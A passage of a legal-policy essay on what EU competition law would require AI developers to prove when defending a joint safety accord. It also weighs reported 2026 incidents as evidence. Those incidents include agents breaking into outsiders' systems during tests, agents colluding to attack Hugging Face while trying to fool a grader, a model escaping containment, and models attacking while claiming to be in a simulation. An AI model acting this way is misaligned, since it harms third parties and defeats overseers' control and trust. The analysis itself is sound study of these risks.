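Neither authority appears to have published guidance on an AI safety agreement by early December 2026, though confidential talks would leave no public record. Constantin wrote on 12 September that nobody had asked Brussels for clearance. Law360 reports that a senior American official said the same month that enforcers needed to hear more about possible collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. Developers that wanted an early answer could start with Rules 1 and 2, which are easiest to describe as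 open standards, and submit Rule 3 separately, so that doubts about the wait do not delay the tests and safeguards.

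## Who must prove what when the science is uncertain

Frontier AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, so nobody can measure how often it does. The signatories of the example accord would have to defend it with test results, models, expert opinion and a few incidents, and a challenger could find an expert to doubt each of these. The outcome may then depend on the burden of proof, which determines who loses when the evidence is evenly balanced, and the standard of proof, which determines how convincing the evidence has to be.

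### What the signatories must prove

The burden of proof starts with the authority or claimant alleging a breach of Article 101(1), which must prove that the agreement restricts competition. If it succeeds, the burden shifts to the party relying on the public-interest test, which must show that the agreement meets every condition. In Tondela, the CJEU required "convincing arguments and evidence" for this, a phrase it had used in December 2023 for the exemption under Article 101(3). The conditions of the public-interest test are still easier to meet than those of Article 101(3), but a party must now prove them to the same standard.

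National judges cannot simply accept an association's claims. Tondela requires them to examine suitability, necessity and strict proportionality in depth, and the CJEU's *ROGON and Others* (2026) adds that they must check "in concrete terms" that a federation's rules are justified. Neither judgment specifies how sure a judge must be. The EU regulation on enforcing Article 101 leaves the standard of proof to national law, so courts in Lisbon and Berlin could both require convincing evidence but differ somewhat in how much they expect.

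The signatories have to provide convincing evidence that a risk of roughly the size they claim exists and that the rule reduces it. They do not have to prove that a catastrophe is more likely than not. If a court required that, no agreement could guard against a danger with a probability of 5 per cent, and most fire regulations would fail too.

### Does the deference in Wouters survive?

The Netherlands Bar had a much easier task in *J. C. J. Wouters, J. W. Savelbergh and Price Waterhouse Belastingadviseurs BV* (2002) ("Wouters"). The CJEU upheld the bar's ban on partnerships with accountants because the bar "could reasonably have considered" it necessary for the proper practice of law. Even though some other Member States might allow such partnerships, the bar was "entitled to consider" that nothing less restrictive would work under Dutch conditions. The Court asked only whether a sensible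 professional body could hold these opinions, without examining whether they were correct.

The difference could decide a case about Rule 3, the 90-day wait. Suppose the signatories' expert believes that the wait lowers the risk of losing control of a model, the challenger's equally competent expert disagrees, and the judge cannot choose between them. The signatories would pass under the Wouters formula, because a reasonable association could side with their expert, but fail under the Tondela formula, because an evenly balanced dispute is not convincing evidence.

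The older deference arguably survives. The CJEU has never overruled Wouters, and in ROGON it still cited that judgment as a source of the exception. The results of the 2026 cases also seem fairly favourable to private regulators. Slaughter and May, a law firm, suggests that Tondela, ROGON and RRC Sports may leave sports bodies more leeway than they seemed to have after the Super League judgment of December 2023. White & Case reports that in RRC Sports the CJEU viewed most of FIFA's rules on agents positively.

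The argument that the Court no longer defers to private rule-makers rests on how it now states the test. In Wouters, it was enough that the bar could reasonably believe no milder rule would work. In Tondela and ROGON, the Court required that no such rule exist, and neither judgment uses the words "reasonably have considered" when stating the test. Advocate General Nicholas Emiliou, who advised the Court in all three football cases, also stressed the limits on private rule-making. The CJEU's *Press Release No 61/25* (2025) summarises his view that, without prejudice to their freedom of association, sports bodies are limited in how they regulate themselves where this significantly affects matters governed by EU law.

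The second argument is stronger. Rulings in favour of private rules show that the Court thinks some of them are sensible, but they do not relieve anyone of the duty to prove it. Wouters also offered unusually good grounds for deference. Dutch law made the bar a public body and charged it with ensuring the proper practice of the profession. The bar had to send its regulations to the Ministry of Justice, and the government could annul any that were contrary to law or the public interest. The CJEU still treated the rules as the bar's own, but a judge could trust the bar's opinion more readily because a minister could correct it. A minister would have no power to annul the rules of an association that AI developers founded themselves.

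### Pfizer: acting before the science is settled

Public authorities often have to act on incomplete science, and EU courts have developed a method for reviewing their decisions. It starts from the precautionary principle, which lets an authority take protective measures against a risk before anyone has fully established that the risk is real or how serious it is.

The leading case concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. The fear was that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria in people, making related human medicines useless. In December 1998 the Council of the EU withdrew the authorisation for virginiamycin and three other antibiotics. Pfizer, the only producer of virginiamycin, challenged the ban in court. According to the CJEU's *Press Release No 48/99* (1999), the president of the Court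 of First Instance refused to suspend the ban while the case was pending, ruling that economic interests could not outweigh the protection of public health.

Pfizer had a good argument against the ban on antibiotic additives, because the EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition had not found the evidence strong enough to justify it. The Court of First Instance nevertheless upheld the ban on 11 September 2002, as reported in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002). The Council could depart from the committee's opinion only if it had scientific reasons of comparable quality.

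The court held that an authority does not need conclusive evidence that the danger is real, but may not act on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk", meaning conjecture that nobody has verified scientifically. The data available when the authority acts must adequately support the claim that the risk exists. *Precautionary Principle*, an analysis of that court's case law, explains that an authority can rely on the principle only after a risk assessment, which estimates how probable the harm is and how serious it would be.

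When missing data make a complete assessment impossible, the authority may still act, quickly if necessary. It must first obtain as thorough an assessment as the circumstances allow, from experts whose work meets standards of excellence, independence and transparency. The judges also rejected "zero risk" as a basis for a ban, since nobody can prove scientifically that a feed additive will never do harm.

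The assessment has a scientific part, in which experts estimate the risk, and a political part, in which the public authority decides how much risk society should accept. Because the treaty gives that decision to the EU institutions, the court checked only for manifest errors, misuse of powers and clear excesses of discretion. Pfizer therefore lost under a standard of review that was lenient towards the Council, and a private association could not assume that it would get the same treatment.

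Later rulings have made the method stricter in some respects. In BASF Agro (2018), the General Court, as the Court of First Instance is now called, annulled most of the Commission's restrictions on fipronil, an insecticide suspected of harming bees. The Commission had evidence of a risk but had not compared the effects of its restrictions with those of doing nothing. An authority must therefore assess its measures as well as the risk. In Blaise (2019), which arose from the prosecution of activists who had damaged containers of weedkiller, the CJEU accepted that manufacturers may supply the safety studies for their own products. It added that authorities must consider the most reliable data available and must not always give the most weight to the manufacturer's studies. AI developers would face the same difficulty, since they would rely largely on tests of their own models.

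### How many alternatives must a party disprove?

A challenger can always think of another milder measure, so the task of proving that none would work could be endless. The CJEU's *Commission v Italy* (2009) limited that burden. Italy banned motorcycles from towing trailers, and the Commission argued that this kept trailers made in other Member States off the Italian market. Italy responded that no technical approval rules existed for the combination, so an unapproved trailer could make a motorcycle unstable or affect its braking.

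Italy won even though it had promised the Commission in 2003 that it would change the rule, and even though it let motorcycles registered abroad tow trailers on Italian roads. A Member State must show that its rule is suitable and necessary, but the CJEU held that it need not prove "positively, that no other conceivable measure" could achieve the aim under the same conditions. The judges accepted that other measures might guarantee *a certain level* of safety, but held that Italy could choose its own level and prefer a general, simple rule that drivers could easily follow and the police could easily enforce.

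The signatories could use the point about simple rules to defend the fixed 90-day period in Rule 3, but the comparison is weak. An auditor can check a date more easily than a judgment that testing is complete. However, Italy had to regulate many motorcyclists at the roadside, while the accord covers a few companies with large legal departments, which can follow a more complicated rule. The Commission also never disputed that the trailers were dangerous, whereas a challenger to the accord very likely would dispute the danger.

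Austria had lost a similar case in 2005. To reduce air pollution in the Inn valley, it had banned heavy lorries from part of a motorway there if they carried certain goods. According to *ECJ Trade and Environment* (2006), the Court's main reason was that Austria should have carefully examined less restrictive measures before adopting such a radical one, and rejected them only if they were clearly inadequate. Because Austria wanted the goods to move from road to rail, it should also have made sure that the railway had enough suitable capacity.

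The two judgments are compatible. A party does not have to disprove every conceivable alternative, but it has to investigate the realistic ones, and the more drastic its measure, the more carefully it has to look. For Rule 3, the realistic alternatives include independent evaluators, published policies on waiting, and a wait that ends when the tests are complete. Signatories that had never compared these with a fixed wait would be in Austria's position. A challenger who merely asserted that a milder measure must exist would have little support from either case.

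### Scotch whisky and the date of the evidence

The CJEU returned to uncertain science in Scotch Whisky Association (2015). In 2012 the Scottish Parliament passed a law allowing ministers to set a minimum price for alcohol, which they planned to fix at 50 pence per unit. The whisky producers' association and two European trade bodies argued that the law restricted the free movement of goods. Scotland defended it as a way to protect health. Nobody had tried this policy in Scotland, so the government had to use a model to predict its effects.

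The CJEU thought that a higher tax on alcohol might restrict trade less than minimum prices. According to TaxLive's *Scotch Whisky Association*, it ruled that EU law does not allow a state to choose minimum prices if such a tax is less restrictive, and left the detailed comparison to the national court. Under the CJEU passages quoted in the UK Supreme Court's *Scotch Whisky Association and others v The Lord Advocate and another* (2017), the government must support its reasons with specific evidence. The national court must then decide objectively whether it "may reasonably be concluded from the evidence" that the measure is suitable and whether a less restrictive one would work. It may take scientific uncertainty into account.

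This standard lies between Wouters and the strictest reading of Tondela. The judge must now draw a reasonable conclusion from the evidence, whereas in Wouters it was enough that the bar might reasonably have held its opinion. In the dispute between two equally good experts on Rule 3, a judge applying this standard might accept the first expert's conclusion as reasonable if her data supported it, even though the other remained unpersuaded.

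The CJEU also held that the national court should consider all the evidence available when it ruled. This mattered in Scotland because researchers at the University of Sheffield published a new study in April 2016, four years after the law was passed. They estimated that a minimum price of 50 pence would eventually prevent 117 deaths a year among hazardous and harmful drinkers. Alcohol tax would have to rise by 28 per cent to prevent as many deaths, and by 36 per cent to prevent as many among the heaviest drinkers alone. A tax rise would also make the drinks that moderate drinkers buy more expensive, while the minimum price would mainly affect the cheap alcohol that poor heavy drinkers tend to buy. Poor harmful drinkers would drink 681 fewer units a year on average under the minimum price, compared with about 181 fewer for harmful drinkers who were not poor.

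The Supreme Court let the Scottish government use this study and narrow its aim in response, provided that the narrower aim fell within the original one. The justices unanimously upheld the law, as Scottish Legal News' *Minimum unit pricing prevails as Supreme Court dismisses Scotch Whisky Association appeal* reports. *Minimum Alcohol Pricing* criticises the judgment for sidestepping the CJEU's concerns about necessity, although it also finds those concerns rather ill-considered. *Evidence and Proportionality in Free Movement Cases* places the CJEU's ruling within a wider trend towards closer engagement with evidence, but recommends caution about its more unusual features.

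Evidence that emerges after the accord is signed could help or hurt AI developers. They could cite new research, but so could a challenger, and a rule that seemed justified in 2026 might fail in 2029 because the feared fault had never appeared. In Pfizer, by contrast, the judges looked at the data available when the Council acted. The relevant date could sensibly depend on the remedy. A court deciding whether to stop the accord should use the latest evidence, while an authority that wants to fine the signatories for past conduct should judge them on what they could have known at the time. No CJEU judgment on the public-interest test settles which date applies.

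The Scottish law would also lapse after six years unless the Scottish Parliament agreed to keep it, and ministers had to report on its effects after five. The CJEU allowed the national court to count this in the law's favour. An expiry date would help the accord in the same way, though six years would be far too long for a technology that changes every few months.

### Can private companies claim the same latitude?

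Pfizer, Commission v Italy and Scotch Whisky Association all concerned measures taken by public authorities. Whether companies can also rely on the precautionary principle under Article 101 is an open question.

In the Scottish case, Advocate General Yves Bot gave two reasons for judicial restraint. First, Member States are entitled to decide how much protection they want for public health. Second, the assessments are complex and the effects of a new measure are uncertain. The CJEU did not adopt his advice in those terms, but the Supreme Court thought the CJEU had probably intended to show at least as much respect for national choices as he advised.

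Bot's second reason applies to developers as well as governments. A company trying to predict whether a model will behave well after three months of use lacks the same data as a ministry would, and if it had to provide conclusive proof, it could lawfully prevent a catastrophe only after one had occurred. The Court held in Bosman that private bodies can rely on the same public-interest grounds as states, and those grounds would be of little use to them if only states could act on incomplete evidence. Cuatrecasas' *Regulations on “home-grown players” could be incompatible with EU law* reports that Advocate General Maciej Szpunar accepted in a 2023 Opinion that private bodies bound by the rules on free movement of workers have some discretion in assessing what is necessary. Szpunar noted, however, that the CJEU had allowed wide discretion only in sensitive matters such as public health.

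Szpunar's Opinion, in a case about football rules that reserved squad places for locally trained players, also gives the challenger some support. Because the rules' aims had a strong economic component, he saw no reason to give the football bodies more discretion than a state would normally have. An AI accord has a safety aim with large commercial consequences, so a judge could either apply the same reasoning to it or decline to.

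Bot's first reason does not extend to companies, because choosing an acceptable level of risk is a political decision. In Pfizer, the Court of First Instance refused to leave that decision even to independent scientists. Weimer and Pisani quote the court's explanation that experts have scientific legitimacy but neither "democratic legitimacy nor political responsibilities". If disinterested scientists lack the authority to decide how much danger the public should accept, competing companies certainly lack it too, since voters cannot remove OpenAI's board the way they can remove a government that is too cautious or not cautious enough.

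The signatories also stand to gain if a court believes them. The Scottish government had no commercial interest in exaggerating the harm done by cheap alcohol, whereas a developer can profit from a joint delay. A developer also runs many of the tests, holds the records of most incidents, and can decide which of them to publish. Even sincere developers might make mistakes that suit them. A judge therefore has reason to require more from developers than from a government, particularly when nobody outside the companies can check the evidence.

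Developers could answer that they are restraining themselves, while Scotland and Italy restricted everyone. That is fair for Rules 1 to 3, but customers also lose something during a delay they have not agreed to. The argument doesn't help defend Rule 4, the refusal to deal with non-signatories.

The best solution is to give developers latitude on the science but not on the level of protection. A court should accept a well-supported answer to the factual question of whether a 90-day wait reduces the yearly risk of losing control from, say, 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, even if that answer is uncertain. Whether the reduction justifies three months' delay for millions of users is a value judgement, for which the signatories need support from a public source, such as a duty in the AI Act or a considered opinion from the Commission. They could still act without such support, but the court should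 then weigh the benefit against the harm without deferring to their view.

### A standard a court could apply

No court has yet set out what companies must prove when they rely on an uncertain risk under the public-interest test. The case law still supports a standard that is demanding but not impossible to meet.

| Point | What the signatories should show | What a court should not demand |
|---|---|---|
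| Hazard | A specific way in which a model could cause the harm, with test results or incidents that independent experts have examined | Proof that the catastrophe has already happened somewhere |
| Probability | A reasoned range, the method behind it, and the best arguments that it is too high | One exact figure, or a probability above 50 per cent |
| Causal effect | Evidence that this rule lowers this risk, allowing for how other developers would react | Certainty about the size of the reduction |
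| Alternatives | A comparison with the realistic milder measures, made before adoption, and an answer to any others the challenger names | Disproof of every conceivable measure |

Evidence of a frightening hazard can make any precaution look worthwhile, so it is easy to overlook whether the precaution works. In Cipolla (2006), a case on minimum fees for Italian lawyers, the CJEU told the national court to check whether the level of fees really correlated with the quality of the service. Similarly, signatories who can show that models sometimes deceive their developers have proved a hazard, but they still need evidence that waiting 90 days makes the deception easier to find or less harmful.

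The more a rule restricts competition, the more evidence it should require, as the Austrian case suggests. For Rule 1, on shared tests and incident reports, a short account of the hazards and of what companies miss when they test alone might be enough. Rule 2 needs evidence that models above the capability threshold are dangerous and that the agreed safeguards work. Rule 3 needs the most evidence because it delays development itself, especially evidence on whether the delay would reduce the danger and whether alternatives would work. Rule 4 would remain hard to defend even with excellent evidence of the hazard, since showing that a model is dangerous does not show that cutting off a harmless start-up would reduce the danger.

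The signatories should commission the assessment before they adopt the rules and give the experts access to unfavourable results. They could keep commercial secrets out of the published version, but the judge and the challenger's experts would need some way to examine the underlying data. The signatories would also need to update the assessment with each new generation of models, because a fault that took 90 days to find in one model might take a week, or a year, in the next.

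## What the evidence of catastrophic AI risk can show a court

By December 2026, the signatories of the example accord could offer a judge far more evidence of danger than they could a year earlier. Much of it concerns AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own by running code and using other software. During tests, some of these agents broke into the systems of companies not involved in the testing.

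A judge could sort the evidence of catastrophic AI risk into three grades. A hazard is *demonstrated* if someone has observed the dangerous behaviour or ability itself. A mechanism is *plausible* if experts can explain how the harm would happen and have observed some of the steps, but not the whole sequence. A *forecast* is an estimate about systems or events that do not exist yet. The grade depends on the size of the harm as well as its type. A break-in at one company can be a demonstrated hazard while the failure of a country's hospitals remains a forecast.

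### Break-ins during testing

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what frontier models can do. In July 2026 it asked agents to break into simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of those runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

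Nine of the ten runs involved Mythos 5, which AISI had used in 43 runs, so the model overstepped in about a fifth of them. A challenger would object that AISI had switched off the developers' safety filters, allowed internet access and given no instruction to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. AISI adds that most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and that it can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The signatories could answer that agents sometimes acted this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI would also be one of their best witnesses because it sells no models.

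The Hugging Face intrusion earlier that month was much larger. OpenAI had intended its test agents to work in isolation, but they found a way to leave one another messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and about 700 of them joined the attack. Two of the investigators work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The investigators found that agents joined in even though they realised the attack was unethical and outside their task. A few agents refused, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

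OpenAI's account also contains most of the evidence a challenger would need. The company ran the test without the safeguards that protect its public products. It later found that a model's tendency to attack computer infrastructure in this test could be more than a hundred times lower under the normal ChatGPT set-up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI also concluded that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. A challenger could argue from this evidence that OpenAI needed solvable tasks and better monitoring, and that neither requires an agreement with competitors.

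The signatories' best reply is that OpenAI's controls failed even after the company tightened them over the summer. On 20 September, another internal model found a gap in the controls and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

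The September escape seems to have done little damage, but it weakens the argument that the July failures were a beginner's mistake. OpenAI has since made further repairs, and its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. In October, though, METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal systems, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. A judge could reasonably conclude that containment is improving but still unreliable.

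### From incidents to a probability

Other developers had similar failures. Anthropic (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained access to outsiders' systems during hacking exercises. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. One outside partner had built all four exercises. According to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026), Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had hacked a third party after an independent testing company made a configuration error.

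These cases show that the hazard is not limited to one company, but they do not show how common it is. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet. It found three incidents involving six runs, or about one record in 23,500. AISI found misconduct in about one run in twelve. The second rate is nearly 2,000 times the first, mainly because the companies' and the institute's tests used different models, tasks and definitions of misconduct. Under cross-examination, an expert could not defend an estimate made by multiplying either rate by the number of AI agents in the world.

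A challenger could also cite Anthropic's later search of about 481 million records, which found no further case as serious as the four. The number of records offers limited reassurance, because Anthropic deliberately searched broadly and included many records from settings other than hacking exercises. The first scan had also missed a group of records containing a break-in from January 2026, which the company discovered only in August.

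None of the known incidents caused anything close to a catastrophe. They are strong evidence that an agent can do serious things nobody asked for, and that its developer may notice late. They are weaker evidence about malicious customers, since none was involved, and weaker still about a model that escapes permanently. The AISI and OpenAI incidents ended after people noticed and stopped the runs, and one of Anthropic's models stopped its attack unprompted after identifying its surroundings as real.

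### Tests of dangerous abilities

Capability tests measure what a model can do when someone wants it to. They are directly relevant to Rule 2, which requires safeguards before the release of a model above the capability threshold, because a criminal would have the bad intention that was missing from the incidents.

The evidence of cyber risk is good. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its new model Claude Mythos Preview because of a leap in its hacking ability. Such a warning also advertises the model, so outside checks matter. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in how well the model exploits software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but could not tell how much better the model was at finding them in practice. AISI's *Our evaluation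 of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

Epoch AI would have to concede under cross-examination that a review of public evidence depends on what others choose to publish. A simulated network also differs from a hospital with its own security staff. Since July, however, the signatories no longer need to rely on simulations alone, because agents have defeated the defences of real companies. The seven-month lead also helps the signatories because, if the old trend held, other models would have had the same ability by about November 2026. One company's safeguards would then have delayed misuse only until a rival released a comparable model without them.

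The biological evidence is more judgement than measurement. Anthropic uses two levels of concern, a lower one for known chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. In its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), it treated that model as having reached the lower level. In November it judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in advance.

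A company can decide to apply safeguards to a model before it has proof that the model is dangerous. When Anthropic first applied its stricter biological safeguards, in May 2025, it said that it could no longer rule the danger out. That is a sensible reason for one company to be careful with its own product, but a court asked to approve a common rule needs more evidence, because a very wide range of dangers cannot be ruled out. The November judgement is easier to rely on in one respect, because a company that wanted to exaggerate the risk would be unlikely to have announced that its newest model fell short of the higher level.

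### A trial with 153 novices

The most direct way to find out whether a model helps people do dangerous biology is to test people in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. The participants attempted tasks that resembled steps in producing a virus. About 5.2 per cent of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

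This is the best evidence a challenger has against the biological part of Rule 2. A randomised trial can separate the effect of the AI from that of participants' talent, and it tests manual skill, which a written exam cannot. If novices with AI fail as often as novices without it, the risk that an untrained person could build a pathogen with a chatbot looks remote, at least for models of that date.

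The signatories could make three replies. The strongest is that the percentages correspond to only about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The trial found no evidence of a large benefit, but it did not rule out a moderate one. The second reply is that the AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, although chance could explain those differences. The third is that someone with a biology degree may benefit more from AI than a novice does. That may well be right, but the trial did not test it, because it included no such people.

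### AI that speeds up AI research

Rule 3, the 90-day wait before a model helps to train its successor, assumes that models already do enough research for their faults to matter there. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents, working without help, completed 46 per cent of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The October share was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

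A challenger would object that researchers chose the tasks. They tend to hand over work they expect an agent to finish, so the figures are weak evidence about the work they kept. Staff may also have become better at choosing, which would raise the share without the models improving. Even an accurate figure would show only that AI contributes a lot to research, not that the contribution is dangerous.

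To support Rule 3, the signatories also need evidence that a fault can pass from one model to the next. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) provides some. The researchers gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on those lists acquired the same trait, although the numbers had no visible connection to it. Harmful tendencies also passed to the student, even after the researchers filtered the lists. The effect did not occur when teacher and student started from different underlying models, so a successor built from scratch may be less exposed.

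OpenAI found a related effect in its July investigation. During one of the training runs behind the model that led the Hugging Face attack, attempts to probe forbidden parts of a system became more frequent, and the training rewarded some of them. Training can therefore strengthen bad behaviour within a model. Rule 3 is meant to prevent a serious fault from growing over several generations of models, and nobody has yet shown this happening in real frontier models.

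### What experts believe

For the largest harms, expert opinion is often the only evidence of probability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is probably the most authoritative summary. It reported that experts disagreed widely on how likely a loss of control is, and that AI systems at the time showed early signs of the relevant abilities but were not capable enough to cause it. The report predates the incidents of July 2026, so a court would want an update.

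Surveys provide estimates of the risk, but not very reliable ones. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely AI is to lead to human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. The median answer was 5 per cent. It rose to 10 per cent when the question mentioned humans' inability to control advanced AI as the cause, although that is only one way such an outcome could occur. The answers are evidence that concern extends well beyond a few eccentrics, but they do not measure the risk, because a narrower question should not produce a higher estimate.

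Debate does not seem to bring the experts much closer together. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg and colleagues had a small group of people worried about AI and a small group of sceptics discuss the subject for eight weeks. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. A judge who heard one witness from each group could face estimates more than 160 times apart.

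Some individual warnings are more dramatic. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. According to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), he reasons that training rewards models for high scores, and that they are learning to manipulate the grading instead of helping people. The July agents did something like this, so part of his argument rests on observation. His claim that models could go from cheating on tests to taking over is a forecast, and a challenger would ask him how many of his earlier three-year predictions had come true.

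One sceptic, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that language models lack the understanding they would need to threaten humanity. That view has become harder to defend as the models have improved. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) has held up better. They point out that a forecaster needs either a record of similar past events or a well-tested theory, and that neither exists for human extinction by AI. Without one of these, an estimate is a personal feeling expressed as a percentage. A court could accept this criticism without concluding that the risk is negligible, because it applies to an estimate of 0.12 per cent as much as to one of 20 per cent.

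Expert forecasts are most useful when they address a specific measure. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), Williams and colleagues asked specialists to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3 per cent without advanced AI help and 1.5 per cent if AI matched a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. It fell to 0.4 per cent if the models had safeguards and checks on synthetic DNA orders were compulsory. This forecast would help the signatories because the precautions remove most of the added risk. But other companies are responsible for the DNA checks, which do not restrict competition between AI developers, so a challenger would ask how much of the reduction could be attributed to Rule 2.

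### Evidence from companies that would benefit

OpenAI and Anthropic both favour a slower pace, and both produced much of the evidence for it. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off powerful products. This is hard to believe of the Hugging Face case, because The Decoder reports that the victim had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. Disclosure has also exposed developers to investigation. TechSpot mentions a Senate investigation of OpenAI, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating both companies.

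A judge should distinguish between what a company admits and what it recommends. OpenAI had no commercial reason to reveal that one of its teams noticed forbidden internet access in late May, almost two months before security staff understood what was happening, so that admission deserves considerable weight. When Anthropic argues that AI development should be paced because testing is difficult, it is recommending a policy from which it might profit, so the court should look for support from other sources.

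Selective evidence is harder to detect than invented evidence. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Helen Toner of Georgetown University was among those who asked for more on 24 July, when OpenAI had published only a brief account of the Hugging Face intrusion. The full technical report appeared on 26 August. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had asked the METR and Redwood investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. This excluded the earlier warning signs in training and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems.

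Wijk and colleagues disclose these limits. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment, and the company could remove non-public information from their text. They state that, apart from marked exceptions, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They partly disagree with OpenAI about the agents' motive. OpenAI calls the search for answers online a primary driver of the incident, while the outside investigators think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic grader worked so that they could fool it. This disagreement makes the investigation look independent and shows why one company's interpretation of its own records is not enough.

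Hugging Face's 23-page report provides a third account, although OpenAI contributed to it (Fortune, 2026). A court that had all three accounts and heard from AISI about its separate test could accept the main facts with some confidence. It would have no comparable check on Anthropic's biological judgements or OpenAI's research figures.

### When a model suspects a test

AI models can behave differently when they treat a situation as a test, but it is hard to predict whether their behaviour will improve or worsen. A model may behave well because it detects signs of an observer, or it may attack a target because it treats the target as part of a game.

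Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it attacked real systems. In July Anthropic took this largely at face value and attributed the incidents to confusion. It later withdrew that interpretation, after its researchers replayed the incident from various points and added clues that the surroundings were real. The model more readily acknowledged possible harm but mostly kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue.

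AISI reached a similar result in its October study, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, even though the model often agreed, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. These experiments help the signatories because they rule out the most obvious innocent explanation, that the model attacked only because it had not been told the target was real.

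The same research makes it harder to trust better test results as evidence that newer models are safer. In Anthropic's replica of one incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A challenger would present this as proof that ordinary product improvement is solving the problem. AISI also found that newer Claude models attacked less in its own replay, but they more often said that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may come from recognising the test. Nobody can yet say how much, and a judge shouldn't assume that the answer favours either side.

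### Results with a short life

Null results, in which researchers look for a danger and do not find it, go out of date quickly in this field. In April 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) reported no confirmed case of any of four frontier models sabotaging safety research. Three months later, AISI's agents were targeting real people. This does not contradict the April finding, which concerned earlier models and a different kind of misconduct, but anyone who had cited that finding in June as proof that frontier agents stay within their limits would have been badly mistaken. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* calls tests of this kind "still nascent".

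Anthropic's experience is more troubling for anyone who relies on pre-release tests, because its checks on Mythos 5 gave no warning of misalignment as severe as the incident revealed. This was partly because the company had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signals about what was real and had no legitimate solution. OpenAI reports that its existing tests also missed unwanted behaviour in a model built to work alone for very long periods. The behaviour appeared during limited, monitored use inside the company.

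The novice trial has the same problem, because its participants used models from mid-2025, which were several generations old by the end of 2026. The signatories could fairly say that a null result for an old model does not show that a new one is safe, but they could not treat it as evidence that the new one is dangerous. If they wanted to rely on a biological risk, they would do well to pay for a larger trial with current models and some trained participants.

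Alarming results also become outdated. OpenAI has rebuilt the systems that its agents exploited in July, and Mythos 5 already has a successor that did better in Anthropic's tests. If a court hears the case in 2028, the incidents of 2026 will be weak evidence about the models then on sale unless the signatories can show that similar faults have kept appearing.

### Grading the three harms

The table applies the three grades to the harms that the accord is meant to prevent.

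| Harm | Demonstrated hazard | Plausible mechanism | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
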